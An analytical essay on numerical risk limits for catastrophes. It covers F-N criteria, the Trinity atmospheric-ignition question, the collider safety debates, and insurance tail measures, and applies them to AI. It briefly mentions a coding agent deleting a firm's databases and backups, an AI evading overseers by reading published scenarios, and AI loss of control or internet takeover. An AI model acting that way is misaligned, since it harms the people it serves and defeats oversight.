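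Koessler and colleagues find that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Many have settled on one in a million a year for individual risk, but they have not reached a similar consensus on accidents with 1,000 deaths. An AI regulator who wanted to copy a limit for such accidents would first have to choose which regulator's limit to use.

### Extending the lines to everyone alive

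The British and Dutch lines are formulas, so one can extend them to any number of deaths. The following table extends them only for illustration, and neither country has proposed such an extension.

| Deaths in one accident | British line, 0.01 / n | Dutch line, 0.001 / n² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 1 billion a year |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 100 million a year | 10⁻¹⁵ a year |
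| 8 billion | 1.25 in a trillion a year | about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year |

The British limit for an accident that kills everyone alive amounts to once in 800 billion years, nearly 60 times the age of the universe. The Dutch limit is about 80 billion times stricter. The choice between the two limits would make little practical difference if the estimated risk were high enough to exceed both. For example, an AI accident with a million deaths and an estimated probability of one in 10,000 a year would exceed the British limit by a factor of 10,000 and the Dutch one by a factor of 100 billion.

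The averages look much less dramatic. If an activity's curve follows the British line all the way to eight billion deaths, the average is

0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8,000,000,000) ≈ 0.23 deaths a year.

An activity right at the British limit would kill an average of 0.075 people a year if the curve stopped at 1,000 deaths, and each further factor of ten adds only about 0.023. An activity that could end humanity might therefore meet the limit and still kill fewer people a year on average than a quarry that loses one worker a year.

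These figures probably don't mean anything, because both countries use their lines for single sites, which mostly threaten different people. A thousand chemical plants at the British limit endanger a thousand towns, whereas activities that could each kill everyone all endanger the same people. A limit on extinction risk would have to cover all such activities together, and somebody would have to divide it among them. Dam regulation already has a small version of this problem, because the Bureau of Reclamation assesses each reservoir separately and does not add up the risks to a city that lies below several of them.

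Nobody could confirm compliance from experience either. To be 95% confident that accidents are rarer than a limit allows, one needs an accident-free record about three times as long as the average interval the limit allows between accidents. The bureau would need more than 8,000 years without a failure at its 360 dams to show that they fail less than once in a million dam-years on average. For the British limit on eight billion deaths, the record would have to last 2.4 trillion years. Engineers can use records to check estimates for less extreme accidents, and Lundqvist (2022) drew an F-N curve from dam failures in the United States.

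Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, a loss that a death toll doesn't count. A disaster that killed 99% of humanity would lie at almost the same place on the diagram as one that killed everyone, and the British line would allow the two almost equally often, even though survivors of the first could have descendants. Anyone who thinks the loss of later generations matters needs a different measure of harm.

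A vertical cut-off shows more clearly than a limit of 1.6 × 10⁻²³ that some outcomes are not for a site operator to risk, however low the operator's own estimate of their probability. Koessler and colleagues give a reason to apply this view to AI companies. They argue that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives to set limits on the harm that a company's products could cause to people outside it.

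The cut-off suits Hong Kong partly because operators there can store less hazardous material or move further from people. Koessler and colleagues note that AI companies offer their services worldwide and that the harm could occur anywhere, so a developer cannot comply by moving to a remote site. It would have to show either that its model is incapable of causing the disaster or that the probability is below the cut-off, and the second would again be hard to prove. A cut-off could still prevent a developer from going ahead based only on its own estimate, because a developer that could show neither would need a government's permission.

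## The Trinity test and particle colliders: tiny probabilities of total catastrophe

Extending the British and Dutch limits to eight billion deaths was a hypothetical calculation, because no dam or chemical plant can kill everyone. Physicists, however, have had to judge whether a real experiment might end life on Earth. They did so before the first atomic bomb test, code-named Trinity, in July 1945, and again before two particle colliders opened. They had no accident records, and a trial run would have carried the same danger as the experiment.

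### The calculation behind the first atomic bomb test

In 1942 Edward Teller, who was already thinking about a fusion bomb, asked his colleagues at Berkeley whether an atomic explosion could start fusion in the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If that energy made neighbouring nuclei fuse, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023) prints a 1991 interview in which Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, recalled working through the problem and finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely".

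Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote a fuller analysis in 1946, a year after the test. The reaction can spread only if the heated air produces energy faster than it loses it, mainly as radiation, so they compared the two rates at different temperatures. To be cautious, they assumed that nitrogen fuses very easily. Even so, the losses were larger at every temperature. In comments that Horgan adds to the interview, the historian Alex Wellerstein notes that the lowest ratio of losses to gains was about 1.6, which made the physicists a little uneasy. But the ratio was that low only at tens of billions of degrees, far hotter than any bomb they were considering could make the air.

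Gregory Breit's group repeated the calculation in 1951 at Teller's request, before the first hydrogen bomb test, and reached essentially the same conclusion. In the 1970s, scientists at the Livermore laboratory found that a runaway reaction would require the oceans to contain 20 times more deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a bomb larger than any that people could realistically build.

### Three in a million

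The best-known probability for this disaster comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's interview with Compton, published in *The American Weekly* in March 1959. According to Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Compton had decided not to go ahead if the chance of a global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly lower. Later writers have changed the number. Horgan gives one in three million, while Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, give three in 100,000 and call the story apocryphal.

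Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, could not see how any meaningful calculation would produce such a figure. The 1946 analysis contains no probability and nothing from which to derive one. When Kent asked Bethe about it in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe also told Horgan that Compton had not seen the calculations. But Compton never corrected Buck's article. Kent infers that Compton probably made the statement, and that he regarded three in a million as roughly the highest acceptable risk to get the bomb in wartime. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million equals nearly 7,000 expected deaths.

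If heated air always loses energy faster than it produces it, the chance of ignition is zero. If the physicists were wrong about that, the chance could be almost anything. A figure like three in a million can therefore only express doubt about their analysis. Konopinski and his co-authors mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and they wanted further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

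### What the Moon's survival can prove

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei at nearly the speed of light. In *Scientific American* that July, the physicist Frank Wilczek compared one hypothetical product of such collisions to "ice-9", a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. The press took up the story, and Brookhaven asked four physicists for a safety review. Wilczek was one of the four, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article on disputes over collider safety.

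Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, examined three ways the collider might cause a catastrophe. It might create a black hole that swallows the Earth, or it might shift empty space into a different state, and the change would spread at the speed of light. It might also produce a "strangelet", a lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. They discussed this third scenario in most detail. A negatively charged strangelet would attract nuclei and might convert them one after another until the whole planet had become strange matter. This would require strange matter to be stable, small lumps of it to last long enough and be negatively charged, and RHIC to be able to make them. Jaffe and colleagues considered each condition unlikely.

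They also had evidence from the Moon, which has no atmosphere to stop cosmic rays. These rays include fast-moving heavy nuclei and have struck the Moon for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. They estimated that iron nuclei from space have hit iron nuclei on the lunar surface about 10²⁸ times at the energies of an older Brookhaven accelerator.

If each collision has the same small probability q of starting a disaster, the chance that the Moon survives n collisions is about e^(−nq). If q is 1/n, the Moon has a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival would not be surprising. As with the accident-free record for dams, 95% confidence requires a limit three times as high, 3/n. A collider that makes m collisions therefore has a probability of disaster below 3m/n. RHIC was due to make 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. If all 10²⁸ lunar collisions were equivalent to RHIC's,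 the limit would be 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. The actual limits are much weaker, because gold is far rarer than iron in cosmic rays and RHIC's energies are higher. They also use 1/n instead of 3/n, as Kent pointed out in a 2015 note, so the Moon's survival is not strong evidence against a risk as high as the limit.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found a gap in the lunar argument. A strangelet produced by a cosmic ray on the Moon might fly off at nearly the speed of light and break up when it hit another nucleus. RHIC's beams collide head-on, so a strangelet made there could be slow enough to survive. They therefore considered rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would end up in newly forming stars and destroy them in explosions like supernovae. A typical galaxy has no more than about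 five supernovae in a thousand years, which limits how many strangelets these collisions can produce.

From this, Dar and colleagues derived a probability below one in 10¹⁹ per collision, or below two in a billion for each year of running RHIC. They concluded that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Kent objected that the result does not support this. If the risk were at the upper limit, a run that long would have a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. Jaffe and colleagues note that the supernova argument fails if strangelets last long enough to do harm on Earth but decay before they reach a star.

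### Two in 100 million, or 120 deaths

The supernova argument puts an upper limit of two in 100 million on the risk over the ten years that RHIC was due to run. Kent multiplied this by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. The table shows the same calculation for the other limits, which depend on assumptions about strangelets.

| Evidence | Highest probability of disaster in ten years | Highest expected deaths |
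| --- | --- | --- |
| Moon, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Supernovae, rapid destruction of the Earth | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Supernovae, slow destruction of the Earth | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Moon, more cautious assumptions | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

These are upper limits, and Kent stresses that the true risk may well be zero. But someone who relies on a limit alone should be willing to go ahead even if the risk is that high. Kent thinks officials clearly would not have approved RHIC if they had known that it would kill exactly 120 people. Anyone averse to catastrophes should find a one in 50 million chance of killing everybody at least as bad. Alvaro De Rújula, who led a panel on the question at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability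 by the world's population.

The first version of the review by Jaffe and colleagues said that even a limit of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism they removed such remarks and declined to say what limit would be acceptable. They now relied on theory, which they thought ruled out a disaster even without evidence from the Moon. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never asked the government to reconsider its approval in light of the revised version.

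Kent derived a limit from British rules on radioactive waste, which set a maximum risk of one in a million a year of killing about five people. For the same average number of deaths a year, the limit on the risk of killing six billion people is about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. The British line for chemical sites, 0.01 / n a year for n deaths, would allow a risk about 1,700 times as high, but a risk of two in a billion a year is still some 1,200 times above that line. If one also counts the people who would otherwise live over the next billion years, perhaps 10¹⁷, Kent's limit falls to 10⁻²² a year.

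Such limits don't account for benefits. Kent partly accepts this objection, but replies that the laboratory should then have argued that the risk was worth taking, instead of calling it negligible. Some people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is below the natural risk from large asteroids, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent rejects this test too, arguing that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

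### When the argument itself may be wrong

Every limit in the table holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Five years after RHIC began running, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, questioned whether the Earth's survival shows that such disasters are rare. People can live only on a planet that has survived, so they would find theirs intact even if most planets had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this by using the ages of planets, and got a limit of 10⁻¹² a year for accelerators. Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that their correction contained "a fundamental error". It works only if whatever destroys planets also prevents them from forming just as effectively, which is implausible for most of the disasters in question.

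Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this kind of doubt into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. What a decision-maker needs is the overall probability:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is one in 1,000. The possibility that the argument is flawed adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, to the roughly one in a billion from the case where it is sound. The overall risk is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

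A lower calculated probability barely reduces the total probability of disaster. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) below 10⁻⁴⁰. With the same two guesses about a flawed argument, the total would still be one in a million.

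A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received the scrutiny given to leading journals. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1–2% of cases. The supernova argument takes about 30 steps, so a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives about a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

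They separate three sources of error, because each needs a different check. The background theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it. The model may leave something out. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected a yield of four to eight megatons and got 15, because they had neglected reactions in one form of lithium. Or the arithmetic may be wrong. If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation, and calculation errors are independent of the other two, the argument is sound with probability

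P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

With a 99.9% chance of getting each right, P(A) is about 99.7%.

A second argument can reduce the danger of error if it does not share the first one's weaknesses. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the second term of the formula drops from one in a million to one in a billion. Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 analysis of the LHC by Steven Giddings and Mangano for this reason. Giddings and Mangano argue that tiny black holes would evaporate at once, and that any that did not would keep an electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would have been caught inside the Earth long ago. Even if both arguments were wrong, a black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have consumed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. CERN's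 official assessment, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), also relied on the survival of such stars.

Arguments from the same field are rarely fully independent, however. Kent notes that the limits from the Moon and supernovae still use theoretical assumptions, so an error in the theory could undermine both at once, just as losing a shared power supply can disable both of a reactor's pumps. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he recommended that somebody play devil's advocate and look for flaws in the safety case. Ord and colleagues suggest having two teams criticise each other's work.

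### The far end of the curve

The formula applies to every point on an F-N curve, but it matters most at the right-hand end. Suppose an activity's calculated curve follows 0.001 / n, a tenth of the British limit. Suppose also that the analysis has a one in 1,000 chance of being badly wrong and that, if it is, accidents that kill a billion or more people happen once in 1,000 years.

| Deaths in one accident | Calculated frequency | Frequency allowing for a flawed analysis | British limit, extended |
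| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 or more | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 9,900 years | 1 in 1,000 years |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 million years | 1 in 500,000 years | 1 in 100,000 years |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 1 billion years | about 1 in 1 million years | 1 in 100 million years |
| 1 billion or more | 1 in 1 trillion years | about 1 in 1 million years | 1 in 100 billion years |

The corrected curve hardly differs from the calculated one at ten deaths. Beyond 1,000 it flattens at one in a million a year, while the limit keeps falling. The corrected curve therefore exceeds the limit by a factor of 100 at a million deaths and 100,000 at a billion, although the calculated curve stays within it everywhere. Plotting a family of curves doesn't help if they all come from the same model. A limit that keeps falling will eventually require more certainty than any single argument can provide, even for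 a harmless activity.

The weak point of this reasoning is that P(X | not A) is itself a guess. If a flawed argument meant a one-in-ten chance of disaster, the overall risk in the one-in-a-billion example would be one in 10,000. If the chance were only one in a million, the overall risk would be two in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what value to use. For the LHC, they calculate that P(X | not A) would have to be below 0.15% to keep expected deaths under 1,000, assuming a one-in-10,000 chance of a flaw. They would want a substantive argument before accepting such a low value.

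Jaffe and colleagues point out that the objections to the lunar and supernova limits for RHIC, even if correct, do not make dangerous strangelets any more likely. Ord and colleagues accept a similar point about trivial actions. Dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, so a mistake in a proof that it is safe would be no cause for worry. The formula therefore can't measure the risk of a collider, but it does show that a calculated probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ is no reason to believe the risk is anywhere near that low.

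### A Compton constant for AI

Engels, Max Tegmark and colleagues propose that AI developers calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that a powerful AI will escape human control. They note that American regulators set numerical limits for other dangerous technologies, such as one case of core damage per reactor every 10,000 years, while guarantees that weaker AI systems can keep stronger ones in check have mostly been qualitative. A Compton constant would be a single probability, not a curve, and would not indicate how many people would die if developers lost control.

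The name also calls for caution, because Compton's figure probably had no calculation behind it. The Trinity physicists could at least compare the energy that air gains with the energy it loses, and the collider physicists could point out that the Moon has survived billions of years of similar collisions from cosmic rays. AI developers have no comparable physical calculation or natural record to rely on.

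The flawed-argument formula can change a low estimate by a much larger factor than a high one. Suppose a developer's analysis has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk of losing control is 20% if it is flawed. A calculated risk of 5% then becomes 6.5%, while a calculated risk of one in a million becomes 2%, which is 20,000 times higher. A very low Compton constant would therefore need a much more reliable argument than a moderately high one.

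According to *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how to respond to warnings of disaster, the probabilities that people claim for an AI catastrophe are "very far from tiny". If so, that answers a common objection to such warnings, which is that by the same logic a minute chance of a large enough disaster could forbid almost anything. The paper concedes that these probabilities are imprecise, contested and based on expert judgement, but regards this as unavoidable when people have to make a choice.

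*In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, a September 2026 article in Homeland Security Newswire, draws a more sceptical lesson from Trinity. It responds to an essay by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who called on the industry to "pace the frontier". Amodei had warned that a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. The article accepts that such possibilities deserve serious investigation, but argues that almost any sacrifice looks tolerable when weighed against extinction, even though the severity of an outcome is little guide to its probability. The Manhattan Project's physicists went ahead after their calculations showed that the air would not ignite, and the article argues that people who warn of an AI disaster should likewise produce strong evidence.

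The comparison is a good reason to investigate before drawing conclusions, but it doesn't settle who has to provide the evidence. In the 1940s, the people building the bomb also showed that it would not ignite the air. Accounts of Compton's rule differ on this point. In Kent's version, Compton would have stopped if someone had proved that the risk was above three in a million. In Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the project was to proceed only if calculations put the risk below that figure. The two rules lead to different decisions only when nobody can calculate the risk, as with the loss of control over an AI system. In that case, the developer can go ahead under the first rule but not under the second.

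## Insurance: loss curves, tail averages and the attempt to price AI catastrophes

An insurer that underestimates a danger loses its own money first, and one bad year can bankrupt it, whereas physicists who underestimate the danger of an experiment put everyone at risk. Insurers therefore have their own frequency-consequence curve, called a loss exceedance curve. It has money on the horizontal axis and shows the yearly probability that losses will exceed each amount.

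A car insurer can read most of this curve off its claims, because accidents are frequent and small. For hurricanes and earthquakes, insurers use catastrophe models. A computer generates thousands of possible storms, gives each a yearly frequency, and works out the damage to insured buildings and what the policies would pay. The frequencies then add up to a curve in the same way as for deaths. If events arrive at a yearly rate λ and Z is the loss from one event, the height of the curve at a loss of x is

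F(x) = λ × P(Z > x).

Suppose a storm hits an insured coast once every five years on average (λ = 0.2), and 5% of storms cost more than $500 million. Then F at $500 million is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, or once in 100 years. If 2% of storms cost more than $1 billion, F at that amount is 0.004, or once in 250 years. The interval 1/F(x) is called the return period. The name misleads some people, because a 100-year loss can happen at any time. Like the dam that fails once a century, it has about a 26% chance of happening within thirty years.

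Insurers often quote a single point on the curve as their "probable maximum loss". Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the 100-year and 250-year losses as common choices. He also lists published estimates of the losses from a cyber catastrophe, which range from $24 billion to $1.1 trillion. The low figure covers insured losses in the United States, and the high one covers five years of losses to the whole American economy. Trout thinks the estimates may agree to within a factor of ten once adjusted for such differences.

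### One point on the curve and the average beyond it

Banks and insurers call such a point the value at risk. At the 99% level, it is the smallest amount that the year's losses have at most a 1% chance of exceeding. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 1% of years. The invented portfolios below show the difference.

| Portfolio | Possible losses in a year | Value at risk, 99% | Expected shortfall, worst 1% |
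| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2% chance of $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| B | 1.5% chance of $100 million, 0.5% chance of $10 billion | $100 million | $5.05 billion |
| One factory | 0.8% chance of $100 million | 0 | $80 million |
| Two independent factories | 1.6% chance of at least $100 million | $100 million | $101 million |

Portfolio B can lose a hundred times as much as portfolio A, but both have the same value at risk. This is because value at risk is the loss at which the worst 1% of years begins, and it doesn't depend on how much larger the losses in those years can be.

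The factory example also shows a second fault in value at risk. Each factory has a value at risk of zero, because its chance of a loss is below 1%, but together they have a value at risk of $100 million. Pooling two independent risks, which is the basis of insurance, therefore appears to create a new danger. A company could reduce the figure to zero by putting each factory into its own subsidiary, much as the owner of a chemical site could satisfy a limit line by splitting the site. Expected shortfall does not have this fault, because pooling risks can never raise it above the sum of their separate values. For the factories, the separate values add up to $160 million, while the value for the pair is $101 million.

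Regulators use both measures. The European Union's Solvency II rules require insurers to hold enough capital for a 200-year loss, which is a value at risk. Switzerland's solvency test uses the expected shortfall in the worst 1% of years.

### When the worst losses dominate the average

How much the two measures differ depends on how quickly the curve falls. Many kinds of catastrophe losses roughly follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a loss above x is

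P(Z > x) = (m / x)^a

for any x above a minimum m. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with a slope of −a, so the British and Dutch criterion lines have the same shape as Pareto tails with a = 1 and a = 2. A smaller a means a heavier tail.

Losses above any amount v again follow a Pareto distribution, with v as the new minimum. On average they exceed v by v / (a − 1), so their mean is v × a / (a − 1). If v is the value at risk, this mean is the expected shortfall.

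| Exponent a | Expected shortfall as a multiple of value at risk | 1,000-year loss as a multiple of 100-year loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 4.6 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 8.1 |
| 1 or below | infinite | 10 or more |

For an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, the multiple in the middle column is only about 1.2. If an insurer knows its 100-year loss exactly but can't tell whether a is 1.5 or 1.1, its estimate of the average of the losses above it could still be off by a factor of almost four.

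A short record makes matters worse because it usually understates the risk. If a is 1.1, the worst 1% of losses account for two thirds of the average loss. A record of thirty losses has a 74% chance of including none of these, and records without them put the average at about a third of its true value. An analyst cannot tell from such a record alone that the largest losses are missing.

The writer and former trader Nassim Taleb calls a related habit of thought the "Lucretius problem", after the Roman poet. People assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen, although every record disaster was worse than any before it. How far the next record may exceed the current one depends on how heavy the tail is. When a new loss breaks the record, the chance that it is more than ten times the old record is 0.1% if a is 3 and about 8% if a is 1.1.

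In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman, writing about climate change, argued that ignorance alone can produce a heavy tail. Suppose a quantity follows a bell curve, and an analyst knows its average but has to estimate its spread from five observations. The true spread may well be larger than the estimate. With a standard Bayesian prior, the chance that the next value will be more than five estimated standard deviations above the average is about one in 500. If the estimate were known to be exact, it would be one in 3.5 million. Weitzman showed that if harm also grows exponentially with the quantity, the expected harm is infinite after any finite number of observations.

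Critics reply that no loss can exceed the value of everything there is to lose. Such a cap makes the average finite, but Weitzman had anticipated this reply and pointed out that the answer may then depend on where the cap is set. Take a 100-year loss of $1 billion and a cap of $500 trillion, roughly the value of everything people own. If a is 1, the expected shortfall is $14 billion, and a cap ten times higher adds only about $2 billion. If a is 0.5, the expected shortfall is $1.4 trillion, and the higher cap triples it. The exact cap therefore matters little for moderately heavy tails, but for very heavy ones it matters more than any other number in the calculation.

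### Stories for underwriters to price

For AI catastrophes there is not even a short record. *Dark Speculation*, the 2025 paper that distinguishes events without known probabilities from events nobody has thought of, tries to fill the gap with invented stories. Its starting point is the usual insurance model, in which the total loss up to time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t).

N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. Catastrophes occur at random at a steady rate λ, so the average yearly loss is λ times the average of Z. The paper divides catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Claims data cover the first group, and the aim is to move events from the third group into the second before they happen.

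The model for this is a yearly American exercise under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. In one year's scenario, a car bomb with radioactive caesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 in the morning. The scenario also gives the amount of explosive, the wind speed and the suburbs downwind. Insurers have to work out what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers, and they need these details to look up which of their customers are inside the contaminated area.

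*Dark Speculation* proposes a similar routine for AI. An agency writes a detailed story about a catastrophe, and underwriters, the people who decide what an insurer will cover and at what price, estimate its yearly probability and the loss. The agency adds the result to its running total, publishes the result and the new total, and writes the next story. If the underwriters estimate a yearly probability of one in 1,000 and a loss of $50 billion, the story adds 0.001 to F(x) at every amount below $50 billion and $50 million to the average yearly loss. An analyst who had only a 20% chance of thinking of this event unaided would underestimate that yearly loss by $40 million on average.

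The paper proposes that one group of people write the stories and another price them. Writers are supposed to be imaginative, and an underwriter who did not write a story can more easily conclude that it will almost never happen. The process can therefore reduce exaggerated fears as well as reveal neglected dangers. It stops when the next story is no longer likely to be worth more than it costs.

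The terrorism precedent supports this plan for estimating losses, but not frequencies. As the paper notes, the Treasury's exercise is mainly about losses. Underwriters can calculate those from addresses and policy terms, but they have no comparable basis for estimating the frequency of an AI attack. A scenario set on one street corner at one particular minute has a probability of practically zero, so it has to represent a group of similar events, and somebody has to decide how broad that group is. If two groups overlap, adding their frequencies counts some events twice.

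The paper models errors in the underwriters' loss estimates but assumes that they average out to zero. That may not hold for an event that has never occurred, because there are no past claims from which to tell whether the underwriters are all wrong in the same direction. The paper also considers underwriters who are too anxious, and finds that they may trigger a ban that the true risk would not justify. It assumes that the average loss per event is finite, which rules out a Pareto tail with exponent a at or below 1 unless losses are capped.

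Two of the limitations it lists are specific to AI catastrophes. Catastrophes may come in clusters, for instance after someone discovers a new way to attack, but the model assumes they occur independently. An AI system trying to evade its overseers could also read the published stories and do something else, so the agency might have to keep some of them secret.

### A threshold and a tail

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to derive the tail from the way a system might fail. A quantity α varies at random, and Perrier suggests computing power or the intensity of attacks as examples. Below a critical value the system is stable and the loss is zero. Above it the system jumps to a different state, as a bent ruler suddenly snaps through to the other side, and the loss may be huge. Perrier argues that the probability of a very large loss is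 then practically the same as the probability that α crosses the critical value, and that large losses can follow a generalised Pareto distribution,

P(Y > y) ≈ (1 + ξ(y − u) / β)^(−1/ξ).

Here u is the level at which the tail begins, β sets the scale, and 1/ξ corresponds to the exponent a. If this were right, a developer who kept α well below the threshold would also limit the chance of a catastrophe, without estimating any losses.

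However, the argument assumes that ever larger losses need only an ever smaller step past the threshold, whereas in the later formulas the required step grows with the loss. In Perrier's main example, the jump grows with the square root of the distance past the threshold. If the loss is proportional to the jump, a loss ten times as large needs a step a hundred times as long, so the probability of crossing the threshold is a poor estimate of the probability of disaster. The square root also gives the losses a thinner tail than α, so they are heavy-tailed only if α already is.

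Perrier calls the model a toy and does not fit it to data. It still gives a reason to look for quantities that developers can monitor. In the model, keeping α below the threshold prevents the jump whatever the shape of the tail. But nobody has shown which quantity α stands for in a real AI system or what its threshold is.

### Ten thousand claims at once

Commercial insurers already cover AI, often unintentionally. Many older liability policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, so insurers may have to pay when it causes a loss. The industry calls this "silent" cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, published a study in July 2026 with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI. The study found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be silent, according to Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks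 multiply*. *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies.

Insurers can easily cover the losses so far. The engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million to fraudsters who used deepfakes of its staff in a video call, and a solar company is suing Google for at least $110 million over a false statement in an AI-generated search summary. The largest sum is Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement of 2025, which EconoFact lists among the major claims. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. According to *The coverage gap*, a newsletter article on AI insurance, they cannot price the risk that a fault in one widely used model leads to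 thousands of claims at once.

A hypothetical insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 0.5% chance a year of a $1 million claim, so it expects to pay $50 million a year.

| Cause of the claims | Average yearly loss | Value at risk, 99% | Expected shortfall, worst 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each firm fails independently | $50 million | about $67 million | about $70 million |
| One shared model fails for all of them | $50 million | 0 | $5 billion |

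In the second row the insurer pays nothing in 199 years out of 200 and $10 billion in the other. Both rows have the same average, and the second portfolio looks safer by value at risk, so only the expected shortfall shows the danger. Insurers call this accumulation risk, and it has the same structure as the risk from a power supply shared by all of a reactor's pumps.

In 2025 AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from standard policies, although AIG said it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, whose subsidiary ISO drafts the wording that most American commercial insurers use, issued its first exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains that the broadest removes bodily injury, property damage and advertising claims from general liability cover. Jones Day's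 *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) points out that these forms are optional, and many existing policies still pay for AI losses. But Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 such exclusions that insurers had filed in 49 states by mid-2026.

Cyber insurers, by contrast, now often state that they cover AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that this cover can be limited. A $5 million policy may pay only $500,000 on an AI claim, and some insurers exclude failures that hit many customers at once, which removes the largest losses from the insured part of the curve. A policy written to cover intrusions may also pay nothing when there is no intruder. In April 2026, for example, a coding agent with valid credentials deleted a software company's databases and backups in nine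 seconds.

An exclusion lowers the insurer's loss curve but not society's, because the same losses now fall on the firms and their victims. It may make firms more careful, since they can no longer pass the risk on, but it may also leave them unable to pay for the damage.

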